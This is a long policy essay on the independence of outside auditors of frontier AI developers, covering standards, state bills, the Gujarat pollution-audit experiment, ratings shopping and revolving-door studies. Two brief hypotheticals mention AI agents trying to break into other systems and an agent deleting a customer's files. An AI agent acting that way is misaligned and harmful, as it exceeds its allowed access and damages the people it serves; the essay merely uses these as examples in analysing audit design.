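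These gaps are easier to understand given who wrote the standard. The Forum's members needed conditions they could meet, and a strict rule on past jobs or donors might have excluded some of them. That is a practical reason for caution in a small field, but it is also a conflict of interest. Bak-Coleman notes that around a third of AEF-1's 39 references are to its authors' own work, and finds that it doesn't engage with the large literature on conflicts of interest in fields such as medicine.

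### The proposals of Brundage and co-authors

Miles Brundage and co-authors proposed firmer rules in January 2026, a month after AEF-1 appeared. Lead auditors could not hold direct equity in the developer, and other auditors would have to disclose any they held. The proposals also include limits on material revenue, conflict registers and cooling-off periods.

Treating lead auditors more strictly is a reasonable compromise, because the lead usually has the most influence over the scope and final wording, and an audit organisation needs to find only one or two leads without shares. The compromise is less convincing when a junior specialist makes the decisive choice. In a test of hacking ability, for example, the engineer who decides how much effort to put into drawing out the model's abilities may affect the score more than the person who signs the report.

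A revenue limit addresses an auditor's fear of losing a large client. Its effect depends on whether it applies to each developer or to the industry as a whole. Suppose a rule let an auditor earn at most 15% of its income from any one developer. Six developers could still supply 90% of its income. Losing one of them would not ruin the auditor, but the auditor would still have good reason to avoid a reputation for being difficult.

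A conflict register is a running record of each auditor's ties and of what the organisation did about them. It has an advantage over a statement written at the end of an audit because people enter ties as they arise, before they know the findings. A reviewer could later compare the register with the list of who worked on which test. Its usefulness depends on what people must enter, and a register designed around shareholdings and contracts would not include a shared flat.

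Cooling-off periods would fill the most obvious gap in AEF-1. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act imposes one on some accountants who want to join a company they have audited. For AI auditors, a period that runs only before the audit would address loyalty to a former employer but not an evaluator's hope of being hired afterward.

### State laws, federal bills and the EU code

AEF-1 and the proposals of Brundage and co-authors are not binding by themselves. Legislators have begun to put independence requirements into law, usually in very few words. Several of the laws concern independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems. Kalkar and colleagues surveyed the American measures as they stood in October 2026.

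| Law or bill | Status | What it provides | Terms on independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Yearly outside audits of large frontier developers from 2028 | Auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" from frontier companies |
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Voluntary state designation for IVOs | Applicants must show "expertise, independence, and documented methods" |
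| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | State registry of AI auditors, who must register by 2029 | The survey mentions only registration |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Pilot with up to five approved IVOs | IVOs are to be expert-led and to use risk standards set by the state |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | Voluntary licence for IVOs | Applicants must show independence from the AI industry, and can lose the licence if it is compromised |
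| FRONTIER AI Act (federal) | Introduced July 2026 | Assessment of very large frontier developers every six months | The Department of Commerce would license the IVOs |

Illinois has the only enacted law in the table that requires developers to be audited. Its requirement that auditors be "financially independent" is also the narrowest in the table. Taken by itself, it would exclude an auditor who owns shares in a developer but allow one who left the developer's safety team a month ago and sold every share. It is stronger than AEF-1 in one respect, because it refers to frontier companies in general, so an evaluator that depended on a competitor's money would have trouble meeting it.

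California's requirement of "independence" is broader and vaguer. The state's Government Operations Agency must decide which organisations have demonstrated it and, depending on how it interprets the word, could in principle ask about past jobs, relatives or donors. But the law does not require developers to use a designated IVO, so if the agency interpreted the word strictly, developers might hire someone else.

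Ohio's bill comes closest to recognising that a whole industry can influence an auditor. Independence from "the AI industry" is a stricter requirement than independence from one client, and the power to revoke a licence means that an auditor's independence could be reassessed after it has qualified. The requirement would be difficult to apply literally, because many people who know how to test a frontier model learned to do it at an AI company. The state would have to decide when such a person had become independent of the industry.

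The federal FRONTIER AI Act was still a bill in early December 2026. Representative Lori Trahan had by then put forward a revised version, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). A separate discussion draft from June, the Great American AI Act, would protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. This could help an honest auditor publish a finding that a developer dislikes, but it would also remove one of the penalties for carelessness and for unconsciously favouring a developer.

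The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI developers refers to "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not settle what that means in practice. The EU's AI Office also held a workshop on how to judge these evaluators. The resulting European Commission report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, covers the qualifications and independence of those who evaluate models that pose what the EU calls systemic risk. The report can inform the AI Office's expectations, but it does not bind developers or evaluators.

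### Which ties the rules cover

In the table below, "general" means that a broad term such as "independence" or "conflicts of interest" could cover the tie, although no provision names it. A dash means even the broad terms do not obviously cover it. The entries for laws and bills follow the survey by Kalkar and colleagues, which summarises each measure in a few lines, so the full texts may contain more detailed provisions. The table omits AB 1405 because it would create a registry, which is not in itself a test of independence.

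| Rule | Money | Past jobs | Future jobs | Family | Friendship | Shared culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Bars control by the developer; competitor's stake disclosed | General | General | Direct equity of spouse or dependant | General | – |
| Forum's open letter | Bars developer ownership, other significant business and payment tied to findings | General | General | General | General | Several evaluators with differing viewpoints |
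| Brundage and co-authors | No direct equity for lead auditors; revenue limits | Cooling-off period | Cooling-off period, if it also runs after the audit | General | General | – |
| Illinois SB 315 | "Financially independent" | – | – | – | – | – |
| California SB 813 | General | General | General | General | General | – |
| Ohio HB 628 | General | General | General | General | General | – |
| Connecticut HB 5222 and FRONTIER AI Act | General | General | General | General | General | – |

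The friendship column has no specific entries and the shared culture column has one, as one would expect, since these ties are the hardest to see. The columns for jobs are almost as empty, even though a former job is easy to check. Only Brundage and co-authors have a specific rule about former jobs, and AEF-1 mentions only current employment. Difficulty of detection therefore cannot fully explain the gaps. A more likely explanation is that nearly everyone qualified to audit a frontier model has worked for a developer, might do so later, or has close colleagues who have.

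The only entry under shared culture comes from the Forum's letter, which asks developers to admit several evaluation organisations with different expertise and viewpoints, and to let them say where their conclusions differ. Unlike the other rules, this one accepts that every evaluator has an outlook and tries to ensure a mix of outlooks. But the letter leaves the choice of organisations to the developer, who could pick several that differ on details but agree about which risks matter. Kalkar and colleagues would make neutrality an explicit professional requirement, under which evaluators may hold views about AI as long as those views do not settle the findings in advance. The principle is sound, but a breach would be hard to prove.

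Laws can also affect shared culture indirectly, by deciding who chooses which risks to assess. Connecticut sets the risk standards that its approved organisations must follow, so a blind spot shared by evaluators and developers need not determine what gets tested. In Ohio, each organisation would choose which risks to assess. The Illinois law and the FRONTIER AI Act focus on catastrophic risks, and an auditor could satisfy either without examining how a model responds to a distressed teenager.

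A hypothetical case illustrates how the rules would work in practice. An auditor is leading an audit of an AI developer whose safety team she left five months ago. She has sold her shares in the company, and her brother, who still works there, owns none. She has dinner with her old team most weeks, and a manager has asked whether she might come back.

As worded, the Illinois requirement of financial independence would not stop her. Under AEF-1, she could truthfully answer that she does not currently work for the developer and that no spouse or dependant holds its equity. The general clause would still require her to disclose potential conflicts, and a conscientious person would list all four ties, but the standard would apparently then allow her to lead the audit. A six-month cooling-off period would keep her out for about four more weeks, but the brother, the dinners and the possible job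 would all remain after that.

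## Checking who chooses, pays and admits the auditor

Even if the same auditor had never worked for the developer, had no brother there and knew no one on its safety team, she would still want the company to hire her again next year, and it could replace her if it disliked her report. Recusal would not help, because the next auditor would have the same reason to please the client. It therefore makes sense to check the terms of an auditor's appointment before her CV or friendships. This check also has the strongest evidence behind it.

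### The Gujarat experiment

The evidence comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays a private audit firm, whose staff visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the air and wastewater, and report to the plant and the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement and reported the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

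The existing system had several safeguards like those people now propose for AI auditors. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a working auditor calls for rules under the White House Accord to stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones in the same way.

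The study covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Random assignment put 233 of them under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
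- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these second measurements backchecks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

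Late in the second year, the colleges also backchecked a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the backchecks exceeded it. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new system cut false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings.

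Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at plants under the new system. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors. This is encouraging for fields like AI evaluation, where clients can't easily find other experts but can change the terms on which they hire them.

Plants also responded to the more honest reports by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the group under the new system. The estimate is somewhat sensitive to a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings. The reductions were mainly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator. In the year before the study, the regulator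 cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants. An honest AI audit may have less effect under the Accord, which has no regulator to act on the findings.

### Why nobody can say which change worked

The researchers introduced the changes as a package and had too few plants to test each one separately. They also expected the changes to depend on one another. Without backchecks, auditors might simply have kept the higher pay and audited no better. Even with backchecks, they would still have had a reason to build a reputation for leniency if they were not randomly assigned.

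Backchecks alone might be a weak deterrent. Suppose a lenient report is worth $2 million to an evaluator in future business, and backchecks catch one lenient report in five. The penalty for getting caught would have to exceed $10 million before honesty became more profitable. If someone other than the audited company assigns the evaluator's work, the $2 million mostly disappears, and a much smaller penalty is enough.

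Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. But it began at the same time for every plant in the new system, so something else could have caused the jump. A developer that adopted only one of the package's four changes could not claim that that change would cut false reports by 80%.

The results may also apply only partly to AI. Many of the Gujarat auditors seem to have made up readings, whereas the more likely problem in AI evaluation is an honest evaluator who leans slightly towards the client. Changing the incentives should reduce both problems, but the experiment did not measure unconscious bias. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms to choose from in the first year, far more than the number of organisations that can test a frontier model well.

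An AI backcheck could work much like the original, with a second evaluator repeating a random sample of the tasks on the same version of the model without seeing the first evaluator's scores. To catch weak elicitation, the second evaluator would also have to choose its own elicitation methods. The results would be harder to interpret than in Gujarat, where a sample of wastewater has a true concentration of each pollutant. Two competent AI evaluators can get different scores for good reasons, and a bonus for agreement might encourage them to copy each other's methods. Publishing and explaining large differences would probably be better than fining whoever had the lower score.

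### Ratings shopping before 2008

Credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis are the standard example of companies choosing their own assessors. Banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the securities they wanted to sell, including bundles of risky mortgages. Kalkar and colleagues recount that a bank that did not get the top rating, AAA, from one agency could go to another that would give it. Investors relied on the ratings, and the value of the securities collapsed when the housing market did.

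Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that support this account. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where one agency charged the companies it rated and the other charged investors. The gap between their ratings was wider when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang looked inside a single agency and found that its internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them. (Analysts who left to join the firms they rated are a separate problem, to do with careers.)

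Shopping for an evaluator can produce a misleading result even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose three evaluators each have a 20% chance of mistakenly passing an unsafe model, and their mistakes are independent. A developer that hires one of them at random has a 20% chance of getting a wrongful pass. If it tries all three and publishes only the best result, the chance rises to 49%. A reader should therefore ask how many evaluators tested the model and whether all their findings are public, as well as who wrote the report.

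In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement under which the rating agencies would take payment upfront. That stops a bank from withholding the fee when it dislikes a rating, much as the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter would stop developers from tying an evaluator's pay to its findings. But the bank can still take its next security to another agency. Several current proposals for AI have the same weakness. According to *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay from the legal research group LawAI, developers would typically choose and pay the independent verification organisations that certify them.

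### Evaluators who need to be invited back

An evaluator that takes no money from developers may still depend on them for access. It might rely on grants, which raise other questions if the donors have links to AI companies, but it cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer allows it. If the developer refuses access after a harsh report, the evaluator could lose its main source of evidence and, soon, the reason its donors support it. Kalkar and colleagues say that independent evaluation currently relies on the goodwill of a small group of frontier companies.

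A reader commenting on a LessWrong post by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compared the position to having a sibling who tells you everything. If the sibling does something seriously wrong, you can tell your parents and lose the sibling's trust, or keep quiet and become complicit. Shlegeris replied that the tension was concerning but that Redwood was mostly not in this position, because it did not depend much on official relationships with developers. Losing them would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat."

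Other assessors need even less from developers. The AI Safety Index and AI Lab Watch, which rate companies' safety practices, don't rely on secret evidence. CAISI could evaluate models from the Chinese company DeepSeek without an invitation because anyone can download them. By contrast, METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models drew on private information from the company.

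Assessors without official access have less to lose by being blunt, but they also know less. Shlegeris describes how AI Lab Watch gave Google a poor security rating because the company had disclosed little about its security. Some people at Google DeepMind said this made the ratings less credible. But a more generous guess would have rewarded companies with poor security for keeping quiet. Outside ratings also can't replace the audits in the Accord, because nobody can tell from a company's website whether its internal controls operate as intended.

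Evaluators who don't need access may be most useful as a check on those who do. If an embedded evaluator reports that a model is safe and an outside group soon finds a serious problem in the public version, readers have reason to recheck the first report. A developer can also reduce an evaluator's fear of losing access by agreeing to give it access to, say, the next four major models, whatever it finds. The agreement would need to specify the access in some detail, since a developer could keep its promise and still allow only two days for testing.

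Kalkar and colleagues suggest two further protections. An arbitration body, rather than the developer, would make the final decision in disputes about access. Evaluators could also report "insufficient evidence" as a distinct finding, which would prevent a company from passing by withholding information. The second idea needs no new institution, so any evaluator could write it into its next contract.

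### Selling other services to the developer

An auditor that also sells the developer something else may have more to lose than the audit fee. Suppose an auditor sells a developer software that monitors the developer's AI agents for attempts to break into other systems. The developer then hires the same auditor to audit its controls, including the monitoring. A critical report would put both contracts at risk, and the auditor's other customers would learn from it that the software doesn't work.

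An auditor that also sells remediation, meaning repairs for the problems an audit finds, has a more complicated conflict of interest. It gains from finding faults, so its first report may be too harsh. Once the developer has paid for the repairs, the auditor has a strong reason to say they worked. A pass after a failed audit is therefore weak evidence if the same firm carried out the repairs, even though the sequence may look rigorous.

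The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American law that followed the Enron scandal, bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues would likewise bar verification organisations from selling advice or remediation to companies they evaluate. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter limits other business only if it is "significant", and a contract for monitoring software might be too small to count but still compromise the audit. A better rule would bar an auditor from assessing anything it had designed, sold or repaired, however small the contract, and would separately limit the total value of its other business with the developer.

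A strict rule has a drawback, because the people who build monitoring tools often know best how monitoring fails, and selling the tools might make a small evaluator less dependent on audit fees. The evaluator could still sell them to companies it does not audit. Anthropic chose Accenture, a large consultancy, as a partner for embedded evaluation in September 2026. Large consultancies are harder to deal with because they could also earn money by advising a developer or by helping other businesses install its models. Income from those other businesses would not appear in a list of payments from the developer, so the disclosure form should include a separate question about it.

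### Pooled funds, a clearinghouse and insurance

The main proposals for reform all take the choice of auditor away from the developer, but they give it to different bodies.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | What discourages leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common practice now | The developer | The developer or the evaluator's donors | Mostly the evaluator's reputation |
| Pooled fund | A fund administrator | Developers, through compulsory fees | Quality reviews that affect future work |
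| Clearinghouse | A federal clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | Accreditation and government oversight |
| Liability insurance | The insurer, which might do the work itself | The developer, through its premiums | The insurer's own losses |

Kalkar and colleagues' pooled fund is the most detailed of these proposals and the closest to the Gujarat system. Evaluators would bid for work by submitting a plan. The fund's administrator would compare prices only among technically adequate plans, and would use rotation or competition to choose among qualified bidders. A developer could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict or a lack of expertise, but could not pick a replacement. The fund would pay evaluators for completing stages of the work, whatever they found. A protected reserve would pay for repeat tests, which neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto. The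 administrator would not see the findings, so it could not reward evaluators for reaching a particular conclusion.

The main objection is that the fund does not exist and creating it would require a law. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that several of the bodies in their design have not yet been set up or given the job. A voluntary fund would be quicker to set up, but its members could stop paying. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, received $130 million through an irrevocable trust and still relies on Meta for further money.

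In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, help finance new ones and assign them to audits. Unlike the pooled fund, it would rely on fees from companies that opt in. That might make the proposal easier to pass in Congress, but it is also its main weakness, because a developer that expected a bad report could stay out. Customers or insurers might press companies to join, though it is hard to know how many would. Garcia and Siegel Singh also say that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. This is in some tension with their argument for a federal body, which would need protection from the same political pressure.

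LawAI's essay takes a different approach, which relies on the law requiring developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated a model's risks would then lose its own money when the model caused harm. A developer could still shop around for a lenient insurer, but leniency would cost the insurer money in a way that it never did for a rating agency. The approach has a historical precedent in TÜV, the German safety inspection organisation, which Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* traces to an association that over 20 entrepreneurs founded to inspect and insure steam boilers.

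The main objection to AI insurance is that the worst AI risks, unlike boiler explosions, are too rare for insurers to learn the odds and could cause many losses at once. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that insurers lack data on how often AI causes losses and how large they are. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that, because so many businesses rely on a few models, many could suffer losses at the same time. An insurer also can't lose more than it has, so it has little financial reason to distinguish between a disaster that would bankrupt it and one ten times worse. CSIS proposes that the government prepare to cover catastrophic losses that the private market can't absorb, but that would move part of the loss to taxpayers and weaken the incentive that makes insurance attractive.

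Before the 2008 financial crisis, insurers had money at stake but still misjudged an unfamiliar risk. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, says they failed to understand mortgage securities and helped to raise the securities' credit standing. Catastrophe bonds, the subject of AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, would at least ensure that money was available when needed. Investors would put up money in advance and receive regular payments from the developer, but could lose some or all of their money if a defined catastrophe occurred. They would still need someone to tell them how likely the catastrophe was. An August 2026 article in Fortune says insurers also lack a trusted third-party basis for evaluating catastrophic AI risks, so insurance may need independent auditors before it can help to produce them.

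The pooled fund has the best evidence of the three, because an experiment in Gujarat tested assigned auditors, separate payment and repeat measurements, which are the fund's central features. Insurance might work well for common, moderate harms, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's files, because claims would soon show which insurers had judged the risk badly.

### What a company can do before the December deadline

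None of these arrangements will be ready by 31 December 2026, when the Accord's signatories are due to have engaged their auditors. A developer can still copy parts of the Gujarat system by contract. It could appoint an auditor for a fixed three-year term, with no right to dismiss it over its findings, and pay each year's fee in advance. It could also set aside money for a second evaluator to repeat a sample of the tests, and let someone outside the company choose both the evaluator and the sample. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can already separate payment from choice by appointing a "skilled person" to review a financial firm at the firm's expense.

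An independent committee of the board is the natural body to choose a company's auditor, since the managers who run the safety controls should not pick the person who checks them. However, the Accord's deadline for hiring the auditor falls a month before its deadline for trying to convene such a committee, so a company that keeps to both dates may have its managers make the choice. It could avoid this by signing a short first contract in December and leaving the long appointment to the committee, provided that the first auditor cannot compete for it. If the first auditor could compete, it would spend its first months working for a client that was about to decide whether to keep it.

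## Checking past and future jobs at the developer

Checking for career overlap means looking at each person on the audit team as well as at the auditing organisation's contract. A fixed term and a fee paid in advance protect the organisation from a displeased client, but they do little to protect the independence of an engineer who hopes to work for that client next year or who worked there until last spring.

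### Loyalty, hope and skill

An auditor who used to work for a developer may feel loyal to it and give old colleagues the benefit of the doubt. An auditor who hopes to work there may not want to annoy a future boss. But people who have worked at a developer know things that improve an audit, such as which records the company keeps and which safeguards its engineers privately distrust. People who debate the "revolving door", the movement of staff between overseers and the companies they oversee, often fail to separate these effects, though each would affect an audit's findings differently.

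| Effect | What it predicts about findings |
|---|---|
| Loyalty to a former employer | Milder findings about that developer but not about its rivals, with the difference fading over time |
| Hope of a future job | Milder findings about any developer that might hire the auditor, especially when it is hiring, unless it prefers to hire tough auditors |
| Skill gained at a developer | More faults found at every developer, and most of all at the one the auditor knows |

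An evaluator's expertise can also weaken audits if they join a developer, which could use their knowledge of the tests to prepare a model for them. The evaluator's old organisation might then report its results honestly without noticing that the tests no longer measured much.

### Evidence that job prospects soften judgement

The most detailed evidence comes from the US patent office. Its examiners decide whether to grant patents, and many leave for better-paid jobs at the law firms that file the applications. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked just over a million decisions to individual examiners and to the firms that later hired some of them. Examiners granted 63% of applications overall. Those who later left for a law firm were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points more likely to grant a patent when the application came from their future employer.

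The office assigns applications more or less at random within each specialist group, and the effect remained after the researchers allowed for how generous each examiner was and how successful each firm was in general. Better applications from these firms therefore seem unlikely to explain it. The patents examiners granted to their future employers also received 21 to 27% fewer citations from later patents, which suggests they were weaker.

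The examiners were also about 5 percentage points more likely to grant patents to other firms in the same postal district as their future employer. Tabakovic and Wollmann infer that examiners did not know which firm would have a vacancy and so tried to stay on good terms with several. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring. If AI evaluators behave the same way, asking them only about job offers will miss much of the problem, because an evaluator can start being lenient long before applying anywhere.

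Credit analysts show a smaller effect. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) studied analysts who left rating agencies to work for companies they had rated. Using other agencies' ratings as a benchmark, it found that these analysts had inflated their future employers' ratings before the move, but found no evidence that they had inflated other companies' ratings. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the effect as modest, at roughly 10% of a standard deviation in ratings.

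Auditors may also go easy on a client because a former colleague now works there. *Former audit partners and abnormal accruals* (Menon and Williams, 2004) looked at American companies in 1998 and 1999, some of which employed a former partner of their current audit firm as an officer or director. These companies had larger abnormal accruals, meaning that more of their reported profit came from accounting adjustments that their business did not explain. An unexpectedly large share of them also only just met analysts' profit forecasts. The auditors may have trusted their old partner too much, or the partner may have known what they would check. Companies with aggressive accounting may also have been more inclined to hire former partners.

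Iacone (2018), in *Auditor's Move to Client Company Can Erode Independence*, reports on an experiment in which 140 managers from the Big Four accounting firms judged the same invented case. When the client's finance chief had left the manager's own firm two years earlier, 76% accepted the client's position. Nearly half did so when the finance chief had come from another Big Four firm, and managers who knew nothing about the finance chief's background were the least likely to agree. The head of the Center for Audit Quality, which is affiliated with the American accountants' professional body, questioned the study's methods and said it was impossible to measure whether such relationships influence auditors' judgement.

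Another experiment points the other way. In the radio item *Alumni Affiliation*, Jackson (2022) interviewed Owen Brown, an accounting researcher at Baylor University, who found that auditors responded more harshly to a client manager's persuasion tactic if the manager had once worked at their firm. The two results may be compatible. A shared past could make auditors trusting by default but quick to react when they notice somebody trying to exploit that trust. However, they may not notice the attempt if the former colleague is good at persuasion.

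### Evidence that job prospects sharpen it

An overseer who wants a better job may try to earn it by doing impressive work. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) tested this on lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. It followed 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers later left for private law firms.

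The researchers judged toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether its lawyers referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether they charged the company's chief executive. Lawyers who left for firms that often defended clients against the SEC had been tougher on all three measures. Damages were 28% higher when a lawyer's later firm was at the 75th percentile for specialising in this work than when it was in the middle of the range. The likelihood of criminal proceedings was 6.8% higher, and that of charges against the chief executive was 7.4% higher.

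On some measures, however, lawyers who later joined these specialist firms had been more lenient if they were based in Washington or if the firm employed many former SEC staff. The study also covers only cases that the SEC chose to bring, so it could miss lawyers who did a company a much larger favour by letting an investigation drop. An AI evaluator could do the same by leaving a risk out of the scope. deHaan and colleagues looked for this kind of favour indirectly, by checking whether lawyers were more lenient in well-publicised cases, which would have been hard to drop, and found no difference. Cox and Thomas (2019) say in *Revolving Elites* that the research is inconclusive on whether staff moves have weakened the SEC's enforcement.

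The study also has some of the only evidence on past jobs. In a smaller set of 195 pairings of lawyers and cases, lawyers who had come to the SEC from private law firms got about the same results as the others. That is mildly reassuring about loyalty, though these lawyers came from firms that represent companies rather than from the companies they were prosecuting.

In *The Job Rating Game*, Kempf (2019) found a similar benefit among credit analysts. She traced the careers of 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's, along with 24,406 of their ratings from 2000 to 2009. She measured accuracy by comparing each first rating with later corrections by a separate team. Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than colleagues rating similar products were 78% more likely to get a job at a prestigious investment bank.

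To check whether the banks had hired people who were already good, Kempf looked at how the same analysts performed when their chances of a bank job changed, for example because banks started hiring more people. A rise of one standard deviation in the chance of being hired improved accuracy by 38 to 44%. A ban on moves to banks could therefore have made the ratings worse, unless the agency had found another way to reward good work.

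But Kempf also found evidence of favours. Generosity towards one bank's deals made an analyst more likely to get a job at that bank, though generous ratings did not improve job prospects in general. According to an article in ProMarket, analysts' accuracy on their future employer's securities began to fall shortly before they left Moody's.

### How both sets of findings can be true

The hope of a better job can make people work harder in general and still make them lenient towards a particular employer. Suppose a model has ten serious weaknesses. An evaluator with no career plans finds six and reports all six. A more ambitious evaluator finds eight. She would report all eight if she were evaluating any other company's model, but she wants to work for this developer and talks herself out of reporting two. Both reports list six weaknesses, but hers probably omits the ones that would embarrass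 the developer most.

Much also depends on the new employer. SEC lawyers moved to law firms that defend clients against the SEC, and a tough prosecutor does not hurt such a firm and may even bring it business. Patent examiners moved to firms that wanted patents granted. AI evaluators who join a developer go to work for the company they tested, so their position is closer to that of the analysts in Cornaggia and colleagues' study.

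It also matters whether anyone will discover mistakes. A bad credit rating eventually shows up in downgrades and losses, which helps banks recognise good analysts. In the patent office, supervisors are supposed to review every decision by a junior examiner, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this review as mostly a "rubber stamp". Few people can repeat an AI evaluation, so an evaluator's leniency would usually go unnoticed too.

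On the other hand, developers' safety teams need people who are good at finding weaknesses, and an evaluator might win a job by breaking a model in an unexpected way. My guess is that this encourages thorough testing more than blunt reporting, since a company can value learning about a flaw privately and still dislike seeing it published.

 This makes the wording of a report, and the weaknesses it leaves out, the places to look for the influence of a hoped-for job.

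### The one-year rule in accounting

The best-known rule on career moves is section 206 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. An accounting firm may not audit a company if one of the company's top executives worked for the firm and, in the words quoted by Auburn University, "participated in any capacity in the audit" during the year before the audit began. Accountants can still change jobs, but a company that hires one as a top executive too soon loses its auditor, which gives it a reason to wait.

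The SEC (2021) rules cover jobs with influence over the company's financial statements, including director, finance chief, general counsel and treasurer. They exempt junior team members who did ten hours of work or less, people who arrive through a merger, and emergency hires that the company's audit committee approves. In the SEC's *Application of the Commission's Rules on Auditor Independence* (2017), the staff add that a job at a subsidiary can count too.

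The wait can last much longer than a year, because the SEC counts back from the start of the audit rather than from the first day of the new job. Suppose a company's financial year is the calendar year and it files its annual report on 1 March. The SEC treats the next audit as starting on 2 March. If an accountant who last worked on the company's audit in April 2025 became its finance chief in December 2026, 20 months later, the company would lose its auditor. The 2026 audit began in March 2026, and April 2025 falls within the 12 months before that.

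The SEC sets no fixed waiting period for people who move from a client to its audit firm, but they must stay out of the audit of any period when they worked for the client. This keeps them from checking their own work but does little to address loyalty to their former employer. Someone who left a company on 31 December could help audit its next financial year.

Studies of the cooling-off period have mostly measured what people think of it. *The effects of a cooling-off period on perceived independence of external auditors* (Wright and Booker, 2010) found that a one-year wait significantly improved how members of the state boards that regulate accountants viewed an audit firm's independence. Research on hires from before the Act suggests that perceived independence can differ from actual independence. Investors gave less weight to a company's reported profits after it hired a finance executive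 from its auditor, but the quality of those profits had not clearly changed.

Critics disagree about whether the rule is too weak or too strict. Lynn Turner, a former chief accountant of the SEC, told Iacone that one year was too short and suggested three years or a ban. An article from the Cato Institute (2008) argues that disclosing such hires, with adequate company safeguards, might work better than regulation. *An examination of perceptions of auditor independence and financial reporting quality* (2010) points out that the rule may make financial reports worse by keeping companies from hiring the candidates who know them best. The experiment with Big Four managers gives Turner's view some support, but it tested only one invented case, and none of this evidence establishes how long the wait should be.

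The rule would work badly for AI if it were copied unchanged. Someone who leaves an evaluator for a developer is more likely to become a researcher or engineer than a finance chief, so a rule limited to senior executives would miss most moves. If a single hire disqualified the whole evaluating organisation, a developer could also get rid of a harsh evaluator by offering one of its staff a job.

### Moves between AI developers and evaluators

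Bak-Coleman's November 2026 survey of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members maps their links with AI companies and donors. Bak-Coleman concludes that staff "move freely" between companies, charities and evaluators, and says the map is not exhaustive. The table lists people named or described in Bak-Coleman's two posts, and one person from Kahn (2026), *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*.

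| Person | Link to a developer | Role in evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Page Hedley | Former policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI | Chief executive and co-founder of Guidelight |
| Miles Brundage | Seven years at OpenAI, until October 2024 | Founder of AVERI, which promotes audits and works on standards for them |
| A METR researcher | Former OpenAI employee | Worked on a report that evaluated OpenAI |
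| A Transluce co-author | Former consultant to OpenAI | Co-wrote a report that evaluated an OpenAI model |
| A METR evaluator | Reportedly in talks about a job at Anthropic | Took part in an assessment of Anthropic |
| Rajiv Dattani | None described | METR board member and former chief operating officer, earlier a founding adviser at Transluce |

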